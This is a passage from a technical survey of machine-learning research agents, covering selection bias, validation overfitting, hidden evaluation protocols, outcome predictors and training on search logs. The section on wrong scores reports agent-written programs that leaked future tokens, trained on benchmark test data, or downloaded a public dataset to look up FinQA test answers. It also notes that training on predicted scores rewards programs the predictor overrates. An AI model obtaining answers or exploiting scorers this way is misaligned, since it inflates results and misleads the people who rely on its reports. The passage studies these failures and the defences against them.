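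Their most useful remedy corrects the reported result without changing the search. They scored the starting instruction and the one in use after 19 rounds on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. The remaining error is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

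### What carries over to training code

Hu and Tang did not test training code. Their formula should carry over, because it requires only a choice between noisy scores, but the 13 to 20 points should not. At an accuracy of 87%, the standard error is 8.4 points with 16 examples and 1.1 with 1,000, and many machine learning tasks have at least 1,000 validation examples. But training adds seed noise, which more validation data can't remove. The formula also assumes that the scoring code is correct, and a bug there can inflate a score by much more than chance does.

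The result about acceptance rules is the least certain to carry over. The strict rules did badly partly because 16 items rarely provide enough evidence to accept anything. With thousands of items and little seed noise, the same rules would accept more of the real improvements.

Ning and colleagues provide direct evidence from training programs. On each of 18 tabular tasks, agents wrote five programs for each of four ideas, such as a different rule for stopping training early. The selection procedure picked the idea with the best average score and kept its best program. Ning and colleagues then retrained that program and scored it on separate data. They did this for one agent with a tight limit on its model calls and for another with more freedom to edit and test its code:

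| Average gain over the starting program (points) | Limited agent | Freer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program, on the data used for selection | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Chosen program, on separate data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs based on the same idea, on separate data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Between a third and a half of the measured gain disappeared on separate data. The winner's curse is one possible cause, but the final programs also trained on slightly more data, and the two parts of the data may differ in difficulty.

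The last row shows a further problem for agents that share findings between branches. New programs based on the chosen program's idea did worse than the chosen program itself, so its score overstated the value of the idea even more than that of the code. AIDE's summary leaves out the code, which makes it easy to credit the idea with the program's full score. However, a few tasks account for most of the difference, and on the typical task it was only about 0.03 points.

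An agent can judge an idea by writing another program or by running the same program with another seed. Ning and colleagues calculate that a second seed was worthwhile only if writing a program took about 10 to 13 times as long as running it. In their experiments, it took about three to four times as long. When each run takes hours, writing takes even less time relative to running, which favours a new program more strongly. However, neural networks often vary more between seeds than these tabular models did, so a second seed would be worthwhile for them at a lower ratio of writing time to running time.

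## Does a longer search overfit, and what prevents it?

A long search can return a worse solution than a shorter one, because the agent keeps finding candidates that improve the validation score but not the test score. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because the search overfits its validation data or because unreliable scoring leads it to choose the wrong candidates. Scoring every candidate the same way, outside the agent's control, was enough to keep the AIRA2 agent's test results improving for 72 hours.

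### Validation and test results drift apart

Toledo and colleagues tracked AIDE's greedy search for 24 hours on MLE-bench Lite, with 20 runs per task. They calculated the medal rate of the solutions the agent would have returned at each point, once using test scores and once using validation scores in their place. The medal rate based on validation scores kept rising, while the real one levelled off and even fell slightly.

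Another experiment extended the search to 90 hours, with 10 runs per task. AIDE stayed level after the first day, but the agents with the improved operators kept gaining. The tree-search agent began to decline after about 50 hours. The greedy agent reached a medal rate of about 53%, six points above the best 24-hour result, before it also declined. Validation results kept rising during both declines.

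### How much would a perfect choice add?

To find out where the loss occurs, Toledo and colleagues gave their agents test scores, which a real agent never has:

| Scores that guide the search | Scores for the final choice | Gain in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Validation | None (the normal setup) |
| Validation | Test | 9 to 13 points |
| Test | Test | 9.4 to 16.6 points |

Using test scores throughout the search and for the final choice gained 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15 for greedy search with the new operators and 16.6 for greedy search with AIDE's operators. Using them only for the final choice produced the full gain for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. The agents had therefore usually found a better candidate than the one they returned.

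These gains overstate what a better selection method could achieve, because the winner's curse applies to test scores too. The highest test score among the candidates is partly due to luck on the test examples, and the same examples determine that candidate's medal.

Toledo and colleagues also took the three candidates with the best validation scores and counted only the best test result among them, which raised the medal rate by about 10 points. This again requires test labels, but it shows that a good candidate is often near the top of the validation ranking, though the exact order is less reliable. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that validation scores alone were only 72.2% accurate at predicting which solution would do better on the test data.

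### AIRA2's evaluation protocol

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2 to avoid this problem. Its protocol, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, has five steps:

1. Before the search, split the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Use the same split for every candidate and every run.
2. Give the agents the labels for the training data only.
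3. When a worker submits a program, run and score it in a separate container, an isolated software environment that the worker does not control.
4. Show the agents only the score on the search set, and use this score to choose parents.
5. After the search, return the candidate with the best score on the final-choice set.

The protocol leaves less data for training, since the final solution never trains on the 20% set aside. Someone also has to prepare the splits for each task, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect agents to be able to do this themselves.

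They compared AIRA2 with a version in which the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. These are the percentile ranks on MLE-bench-30, with standard errors:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |
| Without the protocol | 43.4 ± 3.8 | 56.8 ± 4.2 | 56.3 ± 4.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

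The paper's text gives smaller gains, 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. An uneven number of runs per task might explain the discrepancy. The medal rates in the same table fit 90 runs for the full system, or three per task, but 101 runs for the version without the protocol. Since 101 runs can't be divided equally among 30 tasks, averaging over runs would give a different result from averaging over tasks. With either set of figures, the gain is more than twice its standard error.

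The protocol had already brought most of its benefit after 3 hours, so it must do more than prevent a late decline. However, eight workers had used 24 GPU-hours by then, as much as one of Toledo and colleagues' 24-hour runs. The version without the protocol also lost only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, far less than the standard errors, so it is more accurate to say that it stopped improving than that it declined.

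### Overfitting or inconsistent scoring?

Toledo and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which the search adapts to its validation data and the improvements don't carry over to other data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, attribute it to inconsistent evaluation. In the earlier experiments, the prompts specified five-fold cross-validation, but each program created its own splits and calculated its own score, so a program could win because its split was easy. A longer search gives such errors more chances to occur, so under either explanation, validation scores would rise while test scores stayed flat.

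Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the overfitting explanation in two ways. When they chose AIRA2's final solution on the search set, test results kept improving as the search went on, whereas overfitting to that set should have made them worse. Choosing on the unseen set instead made little difference, though overfitting should have given it a clear advantage. They conclude that noise, not memorisation, caused the decline in earlier work.

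AIRA2's results on individual tasks support the claim that it kept improving. Between 24 and 72 hours, its average rank fell on only two of the 30 tasks, by about two points each. This is good evidence that reusing a fixed, hidden search set did little harm over three days.

AIRA2's ablation is weaker evidence about the earlier agents. Those agents had the labels of their validation data and could adapt their programs to individual examples, while AIRA2's agents saw only a score. Hiding the labels may have prevented overfitting. The ablation also removed the whole protocol at once, so it can't separate the effects of consistent splits, hidden labels and correct scoring code. An experiment with fixed splits and visible labels would help separate them.

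The comparison between the two sets is also limited because every candidate for the final choice came from a search guided by the search set. If all of them had adapted to that set, choosing on fresh data would not have helped much. The steady improvement in test results makes severe overfitting unlikely, but milder overfitting could slow a search's progress without reversing it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that true overfitting may become a problem when agents have more compute.

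*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* provides an independent comparison. Its experiments used the model GLM 5.2 as a coding agent for 24 hours on 29 MLE-bench tasks. Malena is one long session in which the model manages its own experiments. The other methods link separate sessions of up to six hours each. The selection gap is the difference in percentile rank between the candidate with the best test score and the one with the best validation score:

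| Method | Starting point for each session | Chosen candidate | Best available | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | One session throughout | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Chain | The latest candidate | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | The candidate with the best score | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| UCB1 | A balance of good and rarely tried candidates | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-N | Nothing | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

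Best-of-N has the largest gap even though its sessions don't share scores, so overfitting from one session to the next can't explain it. Each session could still overfit its own validation data. The proposed explanation is that independent sessions create different validation splits, so their scores aren't comparable, while Malena can use one split throughout.

A second experiment supports this explanation less well. It tested three remedies for best-of-N with 12 hours per task:

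| Remedy | Chosen candidate | Best available | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation instructions in the prompt | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| A shared starting program with a validation method | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| A fixed split with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

The fixed hidden split should have made the scores comparable, but it reduced the selection gap by only about one point. The shared starting program reduced the gap most, yet the chosen candidates were slightly worse than with no remedy. This may be because programs with the same starting point resemble each other, so a poor choice matters less but the best candidate is also worse. A small selection gap alone therefore does not show that a remedy works. The confidence intervals for the chosen candidates all overlap, so no remedy clearly improved the final result. The shared starting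 program does seem to have reduced both the selection gap and the score of the best available candidate, since neither interval overlaps with the one for no remedy. The researchers consider the experiment too small for strong conclusions.

The hidden split's small effect may differ from AIRA2's gain of about 15 points because a single scoring error can do much more damage in AIRA2 than in best-of-N. AIRA2's evolutionary search keeps choosing a candidate with a wrong score as a parent, whereas the independent sessions in best-of-N don't inherit anything from it.

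Overfitting can also occur with perfectly consistent scoring. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. It had the results of six models and tried 34 methods, all scored by the same procedure. The validation error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a new, seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

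By contrast, *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) found little overfitting in ordinary searches over algorithms and their settings. Validation and test results improved together over up to 200 trials. Those searches chose from a limited set of options, whereas the coding agent could write any method it liked and had only six models to fit. The risk of overfitting probably depends more on the agent's freedom and the amount of validation data than on search length alone.

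### When the score is simply wrong

Averaging cannot correct some scoring errors. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent that had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether the result was a tie. The score was log loss, which is zero only for perfect predictions. The agent's code stored the correct answers as text but configured the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. This mismatch made the function return 0.0 for any predictions.

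A greedy search would return this program at the end, because no later candidate could beat its perfect score of 0.0. Running the program with other seeds or other validation data would give the same score. A quick check would be to score some random predictions, since a working scoring function should not give them a perfect score.

Scores can also be wrong because of leakage, which occurs when the program gets information about the correct answers that it won't have in real use. If several photographs show the same dog, for example, a random split can put some in the training data and others in the validation data. The program can then recognise the dog instead of learning the breed. Fixing the split makes the scores consistent but leaves them all too high.

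Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) found another kind of leak in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, where AI models proposed ways to train a small language model faster. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, but several times during early development, a proposed change to the network also let it use later tokens, so it could see the token it was supposed to predict. They blocked this with a scoring function that makes the network predict one token at a time, and they kept the evaluation settings fixed. In a second task, they put the validation code in a separate file that the system could neither read nor change.

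External scoring prevents a program from reporting a wrong score for itself, but it can't stop an agent from finding the answers elsewhere.

AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11 of the 20 research tasks in AIRS-Bench, but a manual review of the code found problems with five of those 11. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, one program scored a perfect 1.0 by downloading the original dataset and looking up the test answers. The best recorded result was 0.78. On another task, the programs trained on data that AIRS-Bench uses for its test. The problem was less clear-cut on a code-generation task, where the agent used an existing model that had probably been trained on similar or identical problems.

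Hiding the labels offers little protection when the answers are public. A separate set for the final choice doesn't help if the program has obtained those answers too. Restricting downloads would prevent some of these cases, but it would also remove the pretrained networks that many good solutions depend on.

### Remedies for the final choice

Using a separate set for the final choice keeps the search's repeated use of its validation data from biasing that choice. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) explains why this works even if an agent can write any program. The finalists no longer change once the search ends, so their scores on fresh data are as reliable as those of programs fixed in advance. Going from 10 finalists to 1,000 requires only about three times as many fresh examples for the same guarantee. But the guarantee fails if the agent sees the results and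 resumes the search. A separate set also leaves less data for training and search. It made little difference for AIRA2, so using that 10% of the data for training or for a larger search set might have worked as well.

Repeating a run with new seeds reduces a different kind of error, the chance variation between training runs. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve language models, reports results over three training seeds. Most of the standard deviations are between one and three points, but one is 6.9.

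Repeat runs can improve the selection only if they happen before it. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reruns its best experiments with different seeds at the end of each stage. These "replication nodes" provide means and standard deviations for the figures and reported results. They run after a language model has selected the best experiment, so they make the report more accurate but don't change the selection. Rerunning several finalists before the selection would take more compute. If each run takes an hour on one GPU, four extra runs for each of five finalists take 20 GPU-hours.

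Cross-validation uses the labelled data more fully. For a dog-breed program with 87% accuracy, scoring all 10,000 photographs instead of 1,000 would reduce the sampling error from about 1.1 points to 0.3. However, each candidate then needs five training runs instead of one. Cross-validation also doesn't correct leakage or faulty code, and Toledo and colleagues found their large gap even though their agents had instructions to use it. AIRA2 did better with a single small validation set, which suggests that the set's size was not the main problem.

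An agent can also average the predictions of several good candidates instead of choosing one, a method called ensembling. The result then depends less on one lucky score, and the method needs no test labels, unlike submitting three candidates and counting the best. However, every network in the ensemble must run for each prediction, and a candidate with a faulty score can still make the average worse. If the agent uses the validation data to tune the weight of each candidate in the average, those weights can overfit too. Many of AIRA2's strongest solutions on AIRS-Bench are ensembles, but each was a single candidate in the search, so they don't show how well ensembling works in place of the final choice.

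Finally, the model can look for suspicious scores and exclude those candidates itself, as in Du and colleagues' MLExpert harness. This takes little computing time and could catch a perfect score that random noise is unlikely to produce. But the model that made a mistake may not recognise it. In the chatbot task, the agent wrote in a code comment that the labels were 0, 1 and 2. A separate program that recalculates the score doesn't depend on the agent noticing its error.

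## Can predicting a result replace running the experiment?

Prediction cannot yet replace experiments, but it can reduce how many an agent has to run. Language models often correctly predict which of two programs will score higher without running either. In the better tests, agents that used these predictions to choose experiments reached the same result with a third to a half less execution time. The predictions are least reliable when the candidates are nearly equal or the task is new, so an agent still has to run the programs it intends to keep.

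### What a prediction has to be worth

Suppose an agent has written $m$ candidates. A run costs $R$ and a prediction costs $P$. Running every candidate costs $mR$, while predicting all of them and running only the $k$ most promising costs $mP + kR$. The agent therefore saves

$$(m-k)R - mP$$

If ten candidates each take one hour to run and one minute to predict, predicting all ten results and running only the top candidate takes 1 hour and 10 minutes, instead of 10 hours for running them all. If each run took 27 seconds, as in the shortest experiments mentioned earlier, the predictions would take longer than the runs.

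The risk is that the agent discards the best candidate. If this happens with probability $q$, and the best remaining candidate is on average $d$ points worse, the expected loss is $qd$ points. Prediction is worthwhile if the agent can gain more than that by using the saved time for other experiments.

A simple model gives the size of this loss when the agent runs only one candidate. Let the candidates' true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and let the predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with the true scores. The best of $m$ candidates lies on average $\kappa_m s$ above the mean, where $\kappa_m$ is the same expected maximum as in the formula for the winner's curse. The candidate with the best prediction lies only $\rho\kappa_m s$ above it, so

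$$qd = (1-\rho)\,\kappa_m s$$

In this model, the predictor also ranks a random pair of candidates correctly with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$. These are the results for ten candidates with $s = 1$ point:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Pairs ranked correctly | Lead of the chosen candidate | Random candidates to run for the same lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 61% | 0.54 | about 2 |
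| 0.70 | 75% | 1.08 | about 4 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 1.23 | 5 or 6 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.54 | 10 |

A predictor that ranks 61% of pairs correctly therefore saves the agent about one run for every ten predictions. Writing more candidates hardly makes up for a weak predictor. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a similar model to calculate that a judge with 61.5% accuracy would need 907 candidates to match one with 79.4% accuracy choosing from 8.

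### Which of two programs is better?

In January 2026, *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* introduced an agent called FOREAGENT and a test of this kind of judgement. The test has 18,438 pairs of programs that agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks. A language model reads the task description, both programs and a short report on the data, then picks the program it predicts will score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 58.8%. Random guessing gives 50%, and always picking the more complex program gives 50.8%.

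Adding the report on the data raised accuracy from 56.7% with the code alone to 61.3%, while a report on the wrong dataset gave only 56.8%. The model was therefore judging, to some extent, how well a program suited its data. However, it picked the best of five programs only 31.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. An agent that ran only its first choice of five would therefore discard the best program about 69% of the time.

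A real run is also imperfect, since validation scores are only 72.2% accurate, as mentioned earlier. DeepSeek's prediction takes seconds and improves on the 50% accuracy of guessing by about half as much as a run does.

FOREAGENT builds this into AIDE as a predict-then-verify loop:

1. Write ten possible improvements to the current program.
2. Compare them in pairs, and rely on a comparison only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7.
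3. Run the winner and add its real score to the tree.

On five scientific tasks with three runs each, FOREAGENT reached its peak in about a sixth of AIDE's time and explored 3.2 times as many candidates. It also beat a 6% higher share of human entrants. The sixfold speedup is larger than the ranking accuracy suggests, because choosing from ten candidates at 61.5% accuracy should be worth about two runs. The confidence threshold probably helps, since the model is more accurate when it is more confident, but with only fifteen runs in total, luck could also be a large factor.

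A larger test found a smaller speedup. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had the AIRA-dojo agent write 15 candidates at each step. The same language model that wrote them then compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran the winner. They used the 20 research tasks of AIRS-Bench, with ten runs per task and AIRA2's hidden scoring. A score of 1 means matching the best published result:

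| How the agent chose from 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By prediction | 0.711 |
| By prediction, after pilot runs of up to five minutes | 0.729 |
| By running all 15, with only the winner's time counted | 0.748 |

Prediction alone achieved about 40% of the gain that running all the candidates would have achieved, and the pilot runs raised this to 70%. Both versions took about 15 hours to reach the score that the ordinary agent reached in 24. The predictions took 40 minutes per 24-hour run. The improvement is only just statistically significant.

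Training a predictor on real results makes it more accurate. Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 of the FOREAGENT pairs, and it chose correctly on 79.4% of the remaining pairs. AIDE then used ForeCritic to score candidates and ran none of them until its final submission. Across AIDE and two other agents, average task time fell by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, and average scores stayed within 0.01 of the original or rose.

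ForeCritic seems to be more accurate than a real validation run, which is suspicious because all 26 tasks appear in its training data, as do many of the programs, since the pairs reuse the same 895 programs. On pairs in which both programs were new, its accuracy was 71.5%. Its training labels also come from test scores, which an agent in a live competition would not have. Lee and colleagues show how much a predictor can save on familiar tasks, but it may save much less on a new one. They also tried a fast predictor with 56% accuracy, and it lowered the final scores of all three agents.

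### Predicting what a program will print

Predicting which of two programs is better doesn't help an agent fix either of them. Ko and colleagues trained MLE-World, a model with 4 billion parameters, to predict everything a program would print, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. Its training data came from 497,056 past AIDE runs on 17 tasks from MLE-bench Lite.

On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, 77.9% of MLE-World's predictions matched the real output closely enough to lead an agent to the same repair or the same result. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 41.1%. MLE-World also predicted the validation score to within 5% for 78.1% of the programs that had one, but this is less impressive given that predicting the typical past score for the task works 55.2% of the time.

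MLE-World begins each prediction with the type of error the program will produce, or "none", and the probability it assigns to that answer is its confidence score. At each step, the agent writes four candidate programs, uses MLE-World to predict their outputs and selects one. The agent runs the selected program if confidence is low, and otherwise uses the predicted output as if it were real. It always runs a program whose predicted score is the best so far, and never runs one that MLE-World predicts will exceed the time limit.

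Ko and colleagues tried five ways of selecting the candidate, with three 12-hour runs per task:

| Selection method | Percentile rank, one real run per step | Percentile rank, real run only at low confidence | Execution time saved by skipping runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise one candidate repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | 31.5% |
| Compare in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 34.5% |
| Combine all four | 47.5 | 52.1 | 39.8% |
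| Best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 32.6% |
| Best score plus a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 51.1 | 30.0% |

AIDE without MLE-World had a percentile rank of 45.4. The reported gain of up to 22.1% is the relative improvement from there to 55.4, the highest of the ten results. Because the results are noisy, the highest is likely to overstate the true gain. A safer estimate is the average of the five methods with skipped runs, which is 52.0, or 6.6 points above AIDE. These agents also spent only 4.8 to 6.2 hours executing programs, compared with 9.9 for AIDE.

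Most of the benefit comes from avoiding broken programs. In a separate test, the agent had to pick one of four candidates at each of 153 points in earlier searches. A random pick had an average percentile rank of 10.9. Excluding candidates that MLE-World predicted would fail raised this to 16.4, and ranking the rest by predicted score added only 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.8. The small model that wrote the programs made mistakes very often. In earlier eight-hour runs with the same model, only 13% of AIDE's executions finished without an error. A stronger model would write fewer broken programs, so MLE-World would have fewer to filter out.

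### Predicting the size of a change

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict a score instead of giving a preference. In October 2026 they collected 288 ideas for changing programs on eight MLE-bench tasks. Three models proposed the ideas, implemented them and ran each one once. For half of the ideas, the models were told to improve the score, and for the other half, to make a plausible change that would worsen it. Five models then saw the current program, its score and the code change, and predicted the new score.

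After excluding 19 ideas, mostly failed runs, Bansal and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes. $R^2$ is the square of their correlation, and the last column applies the rule from the simple model above, with $\rho = \sqrt{R^2}$:

| Model | $R^2$ | Right direction | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
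| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

These results broadly agree with the tests on pairs. In the simple model, Kimi K3's correlation corresponds to ranking 62% of pairs correctly, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 in the FOREAGENT test, and Opus 5.5's corresponds to 75%. But this task may be easier than choosing among ideas in a real search, where all of them are meant to help, because half of the ideas here were meant to hurt performance.

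Prediction accuracy also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. The accuracy of an agent's predictions on a new task is unknown at the start.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. But any sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict less extreme values than actually occur. An agent instead needs to estimate the real change from the prediction. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of one standard deviation, the real gain averages about 0.8, so an agent should expect somewhat smaller gains than the model predicts.

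### How much of the error is noise?

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they can't tell how well a perfect predictor would do. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this in TasteVal, which compares models with human experts on eight research tasks. They had models predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, using each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive earlier scores, so an error of 0.5 is half that average change.

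Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. To find the lowest possible error, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each with new training seeds. Even a predictor that knew every experiment's true average would have an error of 0.211. The real minimum is higher, because the coding agent may also implement the same description in different ways.

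The models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and the floor, which puts their error near 0.41. If the noise is roughly normal, running the same experiment twice would also give scores that differ by about 0.30 on average. The best predictions are therefore less accurate than a real run, but not by as much as their raw error suggests.

TasteVal's main result is about choosing experiments more generally. Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. Claude Opus 4.8 was the coding agent that ran everyone's experiments.

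The compute multiplier is the expert's compute divided by the model's, measured at the lower of their two final scores because two attempts rarely end with the same score. The weaker attempt is counted as using all 40 GPU-hours, and the stronger one only the hours it took to first reach that score. For example, if the expert passes the model's final score after 10 GPU-hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean over runs and then over tasks.

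Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 means it typically reached the expert's result in about 17 GPU-hours. Each attempt cost \$282, compared with \$9,123 for an expert. Better prediction may explain part of this lead, but the multiplier also depends on how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results.

When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and all validation scores on four tasks, the multiplier of the earlier model Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it suggests that real feedback still matters and that models can't tell which solutions are good from the task description alone.

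### Where predictions fail

Small differences are hard to predict, and they become more common as a search progresses. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied logs of agents improving published research code. The average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% in the first two rounds to 0.3% from the sixth round on. Before any change had succeeded, a model that compared two proposals was right 82.8% of the time when it gave a consistent answer. After three or more successes, it was right only 56.9% of the time, although it gave a consistent answer more often.

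Ji and Ding restored the model's accuracy to 83.5% by showing it the results of similar earlier attempts, so the small size of late gains can't fully explain the drop. An agent should therefore keep the results of its failed experiments. Late in a search, they may help predict the next result more than a longer chain of reasoning would.

Results from other settings help too, but less reliably. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026). The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77 with records from the same setting, and from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different set of tests with records only from other settings.

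Records of past experiments can mislead. In one example, variants of the Muon optimizer had improved the score in most of the other settings, so a simple method that copies the results of similar experiments predicted that a new variant would help. But the program being tested already used Muon, and the variant made its score worse. A language model given no records predicted this change almost exactly.

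Trained predictors are also less accurate when the data or tasks change. On three tasks absent from its training data, only 53.3% of MLE-World's predictions matched the real output. It is weakest at predicting which programs will run out of time, getting the output right in 46% of those cases. This matters because such programs took up half of AIDE's execution time in the eight-hour runs.

Nobody has yet tested prediction on ideas that are new to the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted in TasteVal, and it found none with a new component. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained none either. A predictor trained on such records has no examples of a new idea succeeding.

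An agent that runs only ideas with good predictions may never get the results that would correct its mistakes. In the dog-breed competition, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights in the initial classifier, expecting it to worsen the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a much worse score, but the change improved the score by a large margin. Such an agent would have discarded this idea and recorded no result to contradict the prediction.

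A search can guard against this by sometimes running candidates whose outcome is uncertain. Ko and colleagues gave such candidates a bonus when improving working programs, and the percentile rank after eight hours rose from 38.6 to 45.4. The standard errors were 3.5 and 2.4, so the improvement is only suggestive.

### Is a trained predictor distilled search?

A predictor trained on past runs distils part of a search. AlphaZero's network learns both which moves to consider and who is likely to win. MLE-World and ForeCritic learn only to evaluate, so they can reject bad programs but don't make the proposal model better at writing good ones.

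Even as evaluators, these prediction models learn less than AlphaZero's network does. AlphaZero's network predicts how the game will end, whereas MLE-World predicts the score of one program and not how good its descendants could be. Foster and colleagues tested something closer to AlphaZero's prediction by having models choose, from candidates in old search trees, the one whose branch reached the highest test score. Individual models chose correctly 65–67% of the time, but Foster and colleagues did not train them for this task.

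The amplify-then-distill loop is also incomplete, because Ko and colleagues trained MLE-World only once, on existing logs. Collecting nearly 500,000 runs makes sense for an organisation that works on the same tasks repeatedly, but not for someone entering a single competition.

A predictor could also help train the proposal model. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses predicted scores in place of real ones as the reward in reinforcement learning. This removes the wait for experiments, but the model learns to write programs that the predictor scores highly, including those it scores too highly.

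## How are search results trained back into the model?

Most current systems first train a model to imitate the better parts of other models' searches, then reward it for good results in its own experiments. This training raised the medal rate of MLExpert, Du and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model, from 37.9% to 72.7% on MLE-bench Lite. About 70% of the gain came from imitation, so the result mainly shows that a fairly small model can learn from stronger ones. There is less evidence that a model can improve by training on its own searches.

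### What a finished search offers

A finished search tree contains several kinds of training example. In the invented dog-breed search, AIDE repaired a crashed draft (candidate 3) to get candidate 7, then improved candidate 7 to get candidate 8, which won with a score of 90%.

The simplest option is to train the model to write the best program, candidate 8, directly from the task description. This improves its first drafts but discards what was learned during the search, such as the finding that larger images didn't help.

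Training on the whole path keeps more of this. The model sees the crash, the repair and the improvement in order, so it also learns how to recover from errors. But paths are long, and the model may learn to imitate the mistakes in them. A path that includes only the winner's ancestors also leaves out candidate 4, which showed that flipped and cropped photographs help.

A single improvement step makes a much shorter training example, such as candidate 3, its error message and the corrected code. From this example, the model learns to perform one operator, which any search policy can then use. It doesn't learn why candidate 3 was worth repairing or what to try next.

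A model can also learn which branch to continue. Each training example then shows the candidates so far and the one to develop next. It is hard to know which choice was right, because the search has not developed the other branches as far. In AIDE a fixed rule makes the choice, so imitating it would teach the model only that rule. In MLExpert's harness the model itself decides when to return to an older candidate, so these decisions are part of the text it trains on.

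Finally, candidates with the same parent can form a preference pair. Candidates 5 and 6 both came from candidate 4 and scored 86% and 85%, so the pair would train the model to prefer the change in candidate 5. Pairs use the weaker programs, which imitation discards. But they don't record the size of the difference, and a one-point difference may be noise. Neither MLExpert nor the four related systems described later train on explicit pairs. The nearest equivalent is the reinforcement learning (RL) stage in *Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 16 programs for the same prompt.

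### MLExpert's tasks and teachers

Du and colleagues built many of MLExpert's training tasks from past Kaggle competitions. AI agents searched a catalogue of 11,649 competitions for finished ones with at least 50 teams and no more than 200 GB of data. For each competition they selected, they wrote a task description and scoring code, and held back labelled data as a hidden test set if the original test labels were unavailable. They then ran the whole package and repaired it if a check failed, for example because the same item appeared in both the training and test data.

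This produced 160 tasks, and human reviewers rejected six because of problems with the labels or scoring. Du and colleagues added 134 tasks from an existing collection, MLE-Dojo, and excluded competitions that also appear in MLE-bench.

MLExpert's supervised fine-tuning had two stages. The first used general examples of coding and tool use. The second used 636 complete runs by stronger models. GLM-5.2 produced 412 of these on machine learning tasks, and GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max produced the other 224 on tasks based on scientific papers. MLExpert learned to predict what these models wrote, including their reasoning and tool calls, but not the output of their programs.

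A long run can get worse after its best submission, and imitating the decline would be harmful. Du and colleagues therefore gave each submission a standing $b_j$ between 0 and 1, based on the competition's private leaderboard. They discarded runs that never reached 0.4. For each remaining run with $K$ submissions, they found the first submission with the best standing, $j^*$, and calculated the average relative decline after it:

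$$d = \frac{b_{j^*} - \operatorname{mean}(b_{j^*+1}, \ldots, b_K)}{b_{j^*}}$$

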